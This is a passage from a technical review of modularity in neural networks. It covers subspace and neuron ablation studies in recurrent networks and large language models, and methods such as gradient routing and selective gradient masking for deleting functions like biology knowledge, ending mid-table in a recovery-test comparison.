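The linear figures in the table match the highest values that Saha and colleagues found across all the subspace sizes and stretch limits they tried. Choosing the best setting biases these figures upward, but with 500 test trials per task, chance alone could not plausibly raise an index from 0 to 0.47.

They also tested two pairs of tasks that share computations. For DM1 and DlyDM1, the highest index was 0.05 in the softplus network and 0 in the tanh network. For DM1 and CtxDM1, it was 0.05 and 0.002, respectively. A flexible linear map therefore does not separate every pair of tasks. But these two pairs and the one in the table are only three of the 55 possible pairs among 11 tasks, and only one of the three was expected to separate.

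Their random baselines come from a different set of networks. They trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. Permutations and rotations gave an index near 0 in these networks, whereas a linear map gave about 0.28. Their average accuracies show what each ablation did:

| Ablated subspace | Motion accuracy (%) | Colour accuracy (%) |
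|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 87 |
| Motion | 51 | 84 |
| Colour | 85 | 56 |
| Remainder (z_res) | 72 | 72 |

Chance is 50%, so an index of 0.28 is about three quarters of the maximum possible. The next test compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in random directions. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261 in this test, compared with 0.0009 for the random maps. Maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010.

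The random maps are a weak control. If the subspaces have 15 dimensions, a random one captures on average about 6% of the variation in 256 activations, so ablating it may have almost no effect. A stricter control would draw random subspaces from the directions in which the network is most active. The maps trained on shuffled answers give better evidence, because they went through the same training as the real ones.

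The experiment had no baseline with untrained networks, which matters because Lepori and colleagues found that masks can make even random networks look somewhat specialized. An untrained network cannot do the tasks, so the experimenter would have to keep its recurrent weights random and train only its outputs. If the search also separated Anti and DM1 in that network, the separation would reflect the two tasks' different inputs more than learning in the recurrent units.

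The index also leaves out the other nine tasks, so it would not change even if ablating the Anti subspace ruined performance on Go as well. The 2019 ablations were more informative about effects on other tasks because the team measured performance on every task after each ablation.

### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also report that content separates from style in vision models, and syntax from meaning in language models. For vision, they repainted photographs in the styles of different paintings. They then trained a map on each network's last internal layer so that pictures with the same content lay close together in one subspace and pictures with the same style lay close together in another. They tested the map by retrieval, counting how many of an image's nearest neighbours in a subspace shared its content or style.

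In Swin-Base, a vision model, neighbours in the style subspace matched the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. For content, the ratio was 5 in favour of the content subspace. Both ratios were close to 1 with permutations and after training with random labels. The method also correctly did not separate an image's content from the digit it showed, because the content determines the digit. The separation was weak in the ResNet classifiers.

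The abstract describes both results as dissociations under subspace ablation, but the experiments measure retrieval. Saha and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that they have not yet tested whether removing the content subspace impairs object recognition and spares judgements of texture. Retrieval and ablation can give different results. In the motion-and-colour networks, they found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion well, with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be perfect prediction), but ablating it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

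### What a failed unit-level test rules out

When ablating groups of units gives no dissociation, an engineer cannot delete one function by removing any of the groups tested. A network of 256 units has too many groups to test them all, so an untested group might do better, and a better search raised the tanh result from 0.00 to 0.08. Both results are low, so deleting units is unlikely to work in that network, but the rotated subspaces show that the functions could still be separable.

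An index of 0 at every level does not rule out deletion either, because the index requires selective damage in both directions. DlyDM1 needs everything DM1 needs, plus memory, so ablating the shared part harms both tasks and the pair cannot score well. Deleting DlyDM1 while keeping DM1 requires selective damage in only one direction, and ablating a subspace for the memory might provide it.

A subspace ablation can also become a permanent deletion. Let M be a diagonal matrix with zeros for z_A and ones elsewhere, and let P = Q⁻¹MQ. Each ablation replaces h with Ph. In the networks that Saha and colleagues used, multiplying the recurrent and output weights by P gives the same outputs as ablating at every timestep, because applying P twice is the same as applying it once. This changes the weights but not the number of units or the architecture.

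But the inputs still drive activity in the deleted subspace, and only the weights that read this activity have changed. Briefly retraining those weights might restore the function. Saha and colleagues did not test for recovery, so their subspaces are separable under ablation but not yet shown to be removable.

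## Neuron overlap and ablation in language models

The recurrent networks trained on many short tasks received an input that identified the current task. A language model receives only text and answers questions about grammar and arithmetic through the same outputs, so any separation between its functions must be internal. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such a separation in six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

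Han and colleagues took their hypothesis from neuroscience. Brain imaging suggests that people use different networks of brain regions for language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about physical events, and reasoning about other people's thoughts and feelings. The researchers assigned 46 tasks to these four domains and asked whether tasks from one domain depend on the same neurons, meaning the hidden units of a model's feed-forward blocks. Each of the six models has between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons.

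### Attribution patching

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in a detail and need different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". Han and colleagues kept only the pairs for which a model answered both prompts correctly, and used a task only if the model did this for at least 60% of its pairs. Guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

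The direct way to find the neurons behind an answer is counterfactual ablation of one neuron at a time, with the replacement value taken from the second prompt. For 1,000 pairs and two million neurons, this would take two billion runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation, z.
2. Calculate L, the logit of the first prompt's correct answer minus the logit of the second's.
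3. Use backpropagation, the algorithm that computes updates during training, to find the slope of L with respect to every neuron's activation in a single pass.
4. Give each neuron the score (z on the first prompt − z on the second) × slope.
5. Add up each neuron's scores over all pairs, and select the neurons with the highest positive totals, up to 0.1% of all neurons in the model.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and a slope of 0.2. Its score is (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.6, so swapping its activation should reduce the lead of "are" over "is" by about 0.6. A neuron with the same activations but a slope of 0 responds to the difference without affecting the verb, so it scores 0. The score combines a unit's response to the input with its effect on the output, which Lange and colleagues measured separately.

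The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same throughout the swap, which is often false. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note that a version of the method for connections between components is often inaccurate. They instead measure the slope at several points between the two prompts, but still trust the ranking of the connections more than the estimated sizes. Han and colleagues use the simple version, but mainly need the ranking. They also compute scores only at the last position of the prompt, so they can miss neurons that matter only while the model reads earlier words.

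### Overlap within and across domains

For every pair of tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of top neurons the tasks shared by the number in at least one of the two sets, the same overlap measure Csordás and colleagues used for weight masks. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Because the sets are equal in size, two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. Two random sets would share 0.1%, so tasks from different domains have far more top neurons in common than expected by chance. Even tasks from the same domain, however, differ in most of their top neurons.

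The overlaps were enough to largely recover the domains without using their labels. Han and colleagues linked each task to the five it overlapped with most, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the 46 tasks into four groups. The groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because they fixed the number of groups at four, the result does not show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

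Tasks in the same domain also have similar prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt template, and several arithmetic tasks pose the same kind of problem in digits and in words. To see whether this explained the result, Han and colleagues repeated the clustering using prompt similarity instead of neuron overlap. The best measure, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, reached an index of 0.39, and counting shared words reached 0.12. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they accounted for text similarity, but the coefficient was 0.14 with the sentence measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the cruder ones. Similar prompts may therefore explain much of the overlap, but not all of it.

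They also ran the same procedure on GPT-2-small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, and only 1.6 times without the language tasks. In the six large models, the ratio ranged from 3.5 to 5.9, so the prompts alone evidently do not produce the full pattern. However, GPT-2-small failed because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair, and attribution patching has little to measure when a model's output barely changes between prompts. The comparison therefore cannot show how much a shared template affects the neurons of a model whose output does change.

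An untrained copy of a large model would be a useful additional control. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) compared trained and randomly initialized versions of the language model Mistral 7B and of an image classifier. They selected neurons for each kind of text or image by comparing activations. The pattern of overlaps was similar in the trained and untrained models, although training changed the amount of overlap considerably. Similar inputs can therefore excite the same neurons before a model has learned anything. Attribution patching is less vulnerable to this problem because it also requires an effect on the answer, but Han and colleagues did not test it on an untrained model.

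### Ablating one task's neurons during another

In the ablation experiment, Han and colleagues disabled the top neurons for one task (the source) while the model performed another (the target), replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the target prompt's counterpart. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

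| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within / across domains (%) | Drop on its own tasks | Drop on other domains' tasks | Drop caused by other domains' neurons | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9 / 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| Formal | 20 | 14.2 / 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.83 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7 / 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.59 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6 / 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 0.60 |

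Formal reasoning has 20 tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain, so it dominates the headline figure. If every domain counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be 19.1 points.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating the neurons of one social task lowered accuracy on the others by 7.9 points, only 4.2 points more than ablating neurons from other domains did. For formal reasoning this gap was 30 points. The social result was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146). The contrast does not reflect this weakness, since it is almost the same for social and physical reasoning although the social drops are half as large. The nine social tasks range from guessing an emotion to judging whether an action is moral, so they may not depend on one common group of neurons. With only nine tasks, the test could also miss a real effect.

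Han and colleagues report no ablation of random neurons. Their comparison with other domains partly makes up for this, because those sets have the same number of neurons and each matters to some task. However, the sets do not match in depth, because language neurons also appear in early layers, where the other domains have almost none.

A random control becomes more important as the ablated set grows. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports ablating units chosen for their role in grammar. Ablating the top 0.5% of units had an average effect of 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. For the top 5%, the figures were 15.17% and 12.72%, so most of the damage would have occurred with random units too.

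Widening the selection also made the damage less specific in the experiment of Han and colleagues. They tested four set sizes in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models:

| Neurons ablated | Drop within the domain | Drop on other domains | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 0.44 |

When an engineer tries to delete a domain from a language model, removing a small set of neurons leaves much of the function working, while removing a large set harms the rest of the model.

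The replacement value matters even more for a deletion. In the main experiment each neuron received the value that belongs to the wrong answer, which in the terms of Ahmad and colleagues is a dose of −1. A permanent deletion uses one fixed value, so it cannot do this. Han and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation. Each cell gives the drop within the domain, then the drop on other domains:

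| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

With mean or zero ablation, the damage is still larger within each domain than outside it, so the specificity does not depend on the method. But the drops within a domain average only 4 to 5 points, compared with 18 with counterfactual ablation. Self-repair may hide part of the loss, and weaker neurons outside the top 0.1% may perform much of each function. In either case, the model would still largely work in all four domains after these neurons were removed.

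The tables also describe the neurons for single tasks, not a module for a whole domain. Han and colleagues removed domain-wide sets of neurons only in a demonstration. They zeroed the top 5% of neurons for either language or physical reasoning, then asked the model about a rubber band left in a hot car. The answer had grammatical errors but correct physics when the language neurons were removed, and was fluent but wrong when the physical neurons were removed. These answers illustrate what a double dissociation would look like in ordinary text, but one question cannot establish one.

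### A score that estimates ablation

Overlap predicts the specificity of ablation well in these data. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them has a rank correlation of 0.93, across the six models, with the same ratio for accuracy drops. The two ratios also put the four domains in the same order (language, formal, social, physical). The n-cuts of image classifiers showed no comparable relationship in the rough comparison with the ablations of Hod and colleagues.

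Much of this agreement follows from the method. Suppose task B depends on 100 neurons whose equal effects add up. If task A shares 23 of them, ablating A's neurons removes 23% of B's signal. If A shares 6, it removes 6%. Overlap can then fail to predict the damage only if attribution patching picked the wrong neurons or other neurons compensate for the loss. Han and colleagues tested both possibilities and found that overlap still predicted the damage. They did not test whether the arrangement of the weights or correlations between neurons can predict which functions an ablation will harm.

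The overlap score fits the literal definition of a structural score because attribution patching never disables a neuron. But attribution patching estimates the effect of an intervention, so the overlap score is closer to the score M from the five-rule arithmetic network, which is computed by ablating single weights. Like a weight mask, the overlap score also requires examples of every function, so it doesn't cover functions that nobody has listed.

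Attribution patching does not force a task about Python code to share neurons with one about sums, or prevent it from sharing them with one about emotions, so the grouping into domains is not built into the method. The results are therefore better evidence that large language models divide some of their work by domain than that a score that takes little compute can predict the effects of ablation.

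### Units chosen by their activity

Choosing units by activity alone makes the ablation a more independent test. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language regions. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of meaningless words, all 12 words long, and selected the units whose activation was most reliably higher for sentences. Each unit is one entry of the model's residual stream after a layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 entries each, or 131,072 units, and they selected at most the top 1%.

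Ablating the language units disrupted language in all ten models tested. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B just repeated "fool", but it still finished the sentence correctly after ablation of the same number of random units. Ablating even 0.125% of units had a large effect on three benchmarks when they were language units (0.8 standard deviations) and a small one when they were random (0.1).

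The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. To find units for demanding thought, they compared hard and easy arithmetic. In three of ten models, ablating these units lowered scores on difficult mathematics problems more than ablating random units did. To find units for reasoning about other minds, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and they found the expected effect in four of the ten models. They used only ten stories of each kind, and no model had more than 13 billion parameters, so the units may have been harder to find than in the larger models that Han and colleagues studied.

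Hanna and colleagues also question the language result. A few units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a method that looks for large activation differences is likely to select them. Setting such a unit to zero can ruin any function. A random sample would contain few of these units, so the random control does not rule out this explanation. Setting the same units to their mean activation instead, and testing tasks that do not depend on language, would give better evidence.

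The two studies also disagree about what happens to other functions. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that ablating their language units leaves a model unable to understand its input, and therefore unable to do any task posed in words. Han and colleagues found that ablating their language neurons lowered performance in other domains by only half a point. This may be because the two groups mean different things by language. AlKhamissi and colleagues' units respond to sentences, so they probably help the model read, which every task requires. Han and colleagues' neurons affect which word the model chooses at the end of a prompt, such as "is" or "are", and a reasoning task may not depend on that choice.

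Multilingual models show a similar difference between shared and specialized parts. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that ablating a shared core of about 1% of the parameters disrupted language modelling as a whole, while ablating parameters specific to one language caused smaller, more selective damage.

Even this kind of separation depends on how one chooses the neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes an experiment on 17 models that selected neurons important either for Chinese or for English. Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model. Ablating the English neurons reliably harmed English more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. The sum of the two effects was still significantly positive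 in all 17, so a combined score can hide a missing effect. Changing the measure of importance also changed which language separated, how cleanly and in which direction.

A neuron's preference for one language is even weaker evidence. In *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), Le and Li found that intervening directly on neurons selected for such a preference had almost no language-specific effect.

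### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues asked a related question about connections instead of neurons. They studied five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The other five were functional, using language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which box holds an apple.

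For each task they ranked the connections between a model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks, then took the smallest set of top connections that reached a faithfulness of at least 85%. Faithfulness is

F = (score with only the circuit intact − score with everything corrupted) / (full score − score with everything corrupted)

where "corrupted" means that a connection carries its value from the contrasting prompt. If the full model leads by 4 units, the fully corrupted one by −4 and the circuit alone by 2.8, F is 6.8/8, or 0.85. Unlike an ablation of the circuit, this measures sufficiency.

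The circuits overlapped little, with a median overlap of 0.15 between two circuits for form, 0.11 between two functional circuits, and 0.11 between one of each kind. Clustering the tasks by overlap did not separate the two kinds. Differences in size may partly explain the low overlap, as with the masks for addition and multiplication. The circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average and the one for naming an object's colour contained 3.00%, which limits their overlap to about 0.24. Han and colleagues avoided this limit by selecting the same number of neurons for every task.

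But when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on other functional tasks. Two circuits can evidently share few connections and still partly perform each other's tasks, so low overlap does not guarantee that deleting one circuit removes its function.

Han and colleagues object that the functional category mixes abilities that the brain separates, which could hide real groups. The two studies also count different units, neurons in one and circuit connections in the other. A connection joins whole components, and one feed-forward block in these models contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks could share a connection while using different neurons in the same block.

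### Clusters built from weights

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, report that most neurons specialize mainly in one function and can be grouped into modules by function. They also report that the grouping stabilized earlier in training than the functions of individual neurons did. If so, one could identify a model's modules well before training ends, but a stable grouping does not show that deleting a group removes only its function.

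Pochinkov and colleagues compared groups built from weights with neurons chosen for particular kinds of text. To choose the neurons, they compared each neuron's average absolute activation on the target text with its average on general text. They deleted enough of them to lower the accuracy of next-word prediction on the target by about 20%. In Mistral 7B this took about 3.4% of the neurons on average, and the damage was often specific:

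| Text whose neurons they deleted | Accuracy on physics text | Accuracy on chemistry text | Accuracy on biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 79 | 96 | 98 |
| Chemistry | 98 | 79 | 100 |
| Biology | 98 | 96 | 78 |

(Each figure is a percentage of the intact model's accuracy.)

There were exceptions. Deleting the neurons for philosophy papers left accuracy on the proceedings of the European Parliament at 44%, while deleting the neurons chosen for the proceedings themselves left it at 78%. Testing only on the science texts would have missed this. Stronger deletion was also less specific. In the image classifier, specificity fell considerably when the intended loss on the target was 80% instead of 50%.

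For the weight-based groups, they clustered the neurons in each feed-forward block by their incoming weights, using a version of k-means that makes clusters of equal size, with 128 clusters per layer in Mistral. They then measured how unevenly the neurons for one kind of text were spread over these clusters, on a scale from 0.5 (evenly) to 1 (all in one cluster). The neurons were more concentrated in the trained models than in the untrained ones, so the weights contain information about function. In Mistral, they were more concentrated in the early and late layers than in the middle.

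The clustering in this comparison does not use the texts, so it is a fairer test of structure than overlap between neurons chosen by attribution. But Pochinkov and colleagues ablated the neurons selected by activity rather than the clusters. A cluster could contain many biology neurons and also neurons needed for chemistry. One could delete each cluster in turn, delete random sets of the same size from the same layer for comparison, and measure accuracy on every kind of text after each deletion. This would show whether deleting the clusters that best match one kind of text also causes the most specific damage.

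## Deleting modules from networks trained to separate functions

In a mixture-of-experts language model, a function can disappear from the answers but remain in the weights. Each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each word. *GRIP* (2026) examines unlearning, in which engineers retrain a finished model of this kind to make it forget a subject. The retraining can change the router so that questions about the subject no longer reach the experts that store the relevant knowledge. The knowledge stays in those experts, and anyone who can manipulate the router could recover it.

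### The recovery test

A recovery test checks whether a function was deleted or only hidden by trying to bring it back. In language models, experimenters usually measure how well the model performs a function by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. The forget loss is the loss on text about the function the engineer wants to delete, and the retain loss is the loss on other text. A good deletion raises the forget loss a lot and the retain loss hardly at all.

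The test has four steps:

1. Delete the module and measure both losses.
2. Retrain the damaged network on a small amount of text about the deleted function, often mixed with other text.
3. Every few steps, measure the forget loss on text that the network has not seen, and plot it against the number of steps.
4. Do the same with a reference network that had the same training but never saw text about the function.

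Suppose the intact network has a forget loss of 2.0, and the damaged network and the reference both start at 3.2. If the damaged network returns to 2.0 after 50 steps and the reference takes 350, the deletion left most of the function in place. If both take 350 steps, the deletion worked about as well as never teaching the function. The reference is needed because some functions are easy to learn, so a fast return alone does not prove that a deletion failed. For example, the recurrent networks of Driscoll and colleagues learned a new task by adjusting only 256 weights.

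The curve can also overstate a deletion's success, because a network with general damage relearns everything slowly. To check for this, one can stop training a reference network early, when its retain loss equals the damaged network's, and compare their recovery.

### Training for a higher structural score

One way to obtain removable modules might be to reward a high structural score during training. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, did this with small image classifiers. They divided the neurons on both sides of one weight matrix into four clusters and added a term to the training objective that rewards weight inside clusters. The later version of their measure is

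C = (sum of w² over weights inside clusters) / (sum of w² over all weights)

C, which they call clusterability, is 1 if no weight crosses between clusters and 0.25 if the weights are spread evenly over four equal clusters. It is not an n-cut. They trained a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs for one epoch (one pass through the images), found the clusters by spectral clustering, and trained for ten more epochs with the reward. C reached 0.99, and the network performed about as well as before.

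They then ablated each cluster by setting its activations to zero, and also tested each cluster with the other three ablated. Some clusters could recognize certain classes almost alone, and accuracy on those classes fell sharply without them. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. Another did well on ships and also helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have pointed fronts. The 2024 paper took this as evidence that the training produced specialized clusters, but it did not run the same test on a network trained without the reward.

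Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) added that control in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. Groups of neurons in the ordinary network also specialized in classes, and the clustered network was no more specialized. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 preprint in July 2025.

This comparison is the most direct test of whether raising a structural score makes ablation more specific, and Filan and colleagues could have made it with their tagged networks. C rose from near chance to almost 1, but specialization did not visibly increase. The evidence is limited because the paper shows accuracy for each class only in charts and does not summarize the damage with a measure such as the contrast.

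The measure also covers only the clustered matrix, which joins two layers of 64 neurons and holds 4,096 of the classifier's 271,424 parameters, or 1.5%. Another 262,144 weights, earlier in the network, connect every image feature to every neuron in the first fully connected layer. Each cluster can therefore receive information about all ten classes, so the clusters need not specialize in different classes. Béna and Goodman likewise found that the modules in their two-module networks specialized much less when both received both digits.

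Ablation itself may make the ordinary network look specialized, as it did with the arbitrary groups of neurons that Lillian and colleagues set to zero in a robot's control network.

Golechha and colleagues found one consistent benefit. They removed connections one by one, as long as the network could still recognize a given class, and counted the parameters left in the resulting circuit. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the clustered network's. On handwritten digits, the ten differences in the 2024 paper average about 38% and range from 8% to 68%. A smaller circuit is easier to study, but finding a circuit that is sufficient to recognize a class does not show that the class can be removed from the network.

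The results for language models were weaker. Fine-tuning Pythia-70m, a small language model, for two epochs raised C from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters, so the training changed the weights as intended. But in Gemma, which they trained on chemistry questions, neither the clustered nor the ordinary model had clusters that specialized in one category of question, and the clustered model performed worse. In GPT-2, keeping only one cluster in the fifth layer made the clustered model fail on about 80% of samples, far more than the ordinary model. (Another GPT-2 chart counts how many clusters can answer a sample alone. The main text and the appendix interpret it in opposite ways, so it supports neither model.)

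The networks were not retrained after ablation. In the image classifier, deleting a cluster leaves almost all the weights in the earlier layers in place, including those that extract features from the photographs. If the classifier could no longer recognize a class after a deletion, retraining would probably restore that ability quickly, because it would only have to reconnect those features to the output.

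Brain-inspired modular training raises structural scores by giving each neuron a position in space and penalizing long connections (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023, *Seeing is Believing*). *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes its three ingredients: an L1 penalty on the weights, a penalty that grows with the distance between connected neurons, and occasional swaps of neurons. A swap exchanges the positions of two neurons, together with their connections, to shorten the wiring without changing what the network computes.

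On simple tasks, this training produced modules that are visible in a drawing of the network, and it gave the highest Q on every test problem. Q does not depend on the positions of the neurons, so a tidy drawing alone cannot produce a high Q, but sparsity can, as in random graphs.

The 2024 evaluation studied the method through automated circuit discovery, which searches for a small set of connections that can perform a task, so it again concerns whether part of a network is sufficient for the task. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. It also proposed ways to find and characterize the resulting modules, which could help an engineer choose one to delete.

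### Routing a function into a chosen module

A network can also learn a function in a place that the engineer has chosen in advance. During ordinary training, backpropagation sends a signal from the output back through the network, and this signal determines how each weight changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the signal by a number α that depends on the training example. For a unit v that feeds units u, the signal becomes

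signal(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) × signal(u) × ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the backward signal along one connection. The α values don't change how the network computes its output. Suppose the output is the sum of units a and b, and α is 0 for b on stories about forests. Unit b still contributes to the output on those stories, but training on them updates only the weights leading into a.

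Their first experiment used a network that compresses a picture of a digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. They trained the first 16 numbers only on the digits 0 to 4, and the other 16 only on the digits 5 to 9. After training, they fitted a new decoder to the second half alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation is not automatic, because a network trained on only one set of digits usually compresses the other set well enough to reconstruct it. Fitting a new decoder is also a stricter test than ablation, since the new decoder can use information that the original one did not.

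To delete a function from a language model, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Expand: add new neurons to certain layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch, but on selected words in the forget data, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that mainly the new neurons learn.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the other data to repair the damage.

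They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget data were the 20% of stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands. They compared it with three other methods. Data filtering trains a new model without the forget stories, so it provides the reference for the recovery test. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes a trained model to corrupt its internal activations on the forget data. DEMix gives the forget stories and the other stories separate feed-forward blocks, and the forget block was deleted after training.

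For the recovery test, they retrained each model on 64 forget stories and recorded the lowest forget loss along the way. With all the forget stories labelled correctly, data filtering resisted retraining best. RMU had the highest forget loss before retraining, but retraining undid most of it. Expand, Route, Ablate seemed more durable than RMU, but after correction for its general loss of ability, the two were equally durable. So with perfect labels, routing a function into a module and deleting the module resisted retraining less well than never learning the function. Combining Expand, Route, Ablate with RMU worked better than either alone.

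The result changed when some forget stories had no label and the training treated them as ordinary stories. Expand, Route, Ablate then beat every other method, including data filtering, both before and after retraining. A filtered model learns about forests from every forest story the filter misses. In a routed model, the neurons that already specialize in forests seem to do most of the processing of unlabelled forest stories. This reduces the errors on those stories, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. DEMix did not benefit from absorption, because its separate block for forget stories never processed the unlabelled ones.

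Absorption also occurred in a larger model when training routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Colorado and Texas, although training had not routed them.

Routing had a cost, because the retain loss rose in proportion to the amount of data they routed. This cost was more visible in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, in which they routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They deleted those neurons, fine-tuned the model on general web text for 32 steps, and then retrained it on two virology examples for 20 steps. The figures show how much higher the loss was than before the deletion:

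| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed words | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Immediately after the deletion, performance fell more on general text than on virology, so the contrast was slightly negative (−0.07). The damage became specific to virology only after the repair, when the contrast was 0.70. Excluding the 20 routed words made little difference, so the lasting damage was not limited to predicting those words. But a loss increase of 0.182 means that the typical probability of the correct word fell by only about 17%, and the figures include no comparison with a model that never saw virology texts. They show that some damage survived retraining on two examples, which is a very mild recovery test.

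Cloud and colleagues also routed the behaviours of an agent that could walk to a diamond or a ghost on a small grid. In most episodes the trainers could not see which it had reached. When they could, they updated only the expert network assigned to that square. After training, the agent went to diamonds when it used only the diamond expert, even when nobody could check. With supervision of 5% of the squares, this method did about as well as others did with 30%.

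### Masking the gradients of weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method in two ways. The first is where they block learning. Gradient routing blocks the signal at the activations of some layers, which also disturbs learning in earlier layers and still lets the forget data change some weights outside the module. Shilov and colleagues calculate every gradient as usual and then set the gradients of all weights outside the module to zero. They call this selective gradient masking. The second change prepares the rest of the network for the deletion. Before training, they reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer as the module, and then treat each text according to its label:

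- On text that a classifier confidently labels as forget data, only the module's weights change.
- On text that it confidently labels as other data, they set the module's weights to zero while the model processes it, so the rest of the network learns to work without the module.
- On all remaining text, the whole network trains normally.

After training, they set the module's weights to zero permanently.

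The first experiment was an attempt to delete Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. The measure of how much Spanish escaped the module was the number of Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words) an ordinary model would need to reach the same forget loss. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after deletion the model's forget loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns fully from whatever passes the filter.

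Leakage fell as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although the module stayed the same size. The weights that unlabelled Spanish text would change most, relative to their size, were mainly inside the module, which is direct evidence of absorption.

The more realistic test tried to delete biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, the module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. Wikipedia's own classifier labelled the articles, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two models trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

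Before measuring the losses, they adjusted each model's output with one trained number per word, which raises or lowers that word's score everywhere. Without this step, a deletion that merely made biology terms extremely improbable would look like a large loss of knowledge. Their model had a higher forget loss than both filtered models, and the increase was spread over many biology words. Its retain loss was slightly higher than that of an ordinary model trained on everything. The difference was about the same as the increase from cutting the ordinary model's computation by 5% (the paper also gives 6%).

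For the recovery test, they retrained every model on equal parts biology and other text, using 260,000 biology tokens per step, until the forget loss reached that of the unfiltered model:

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
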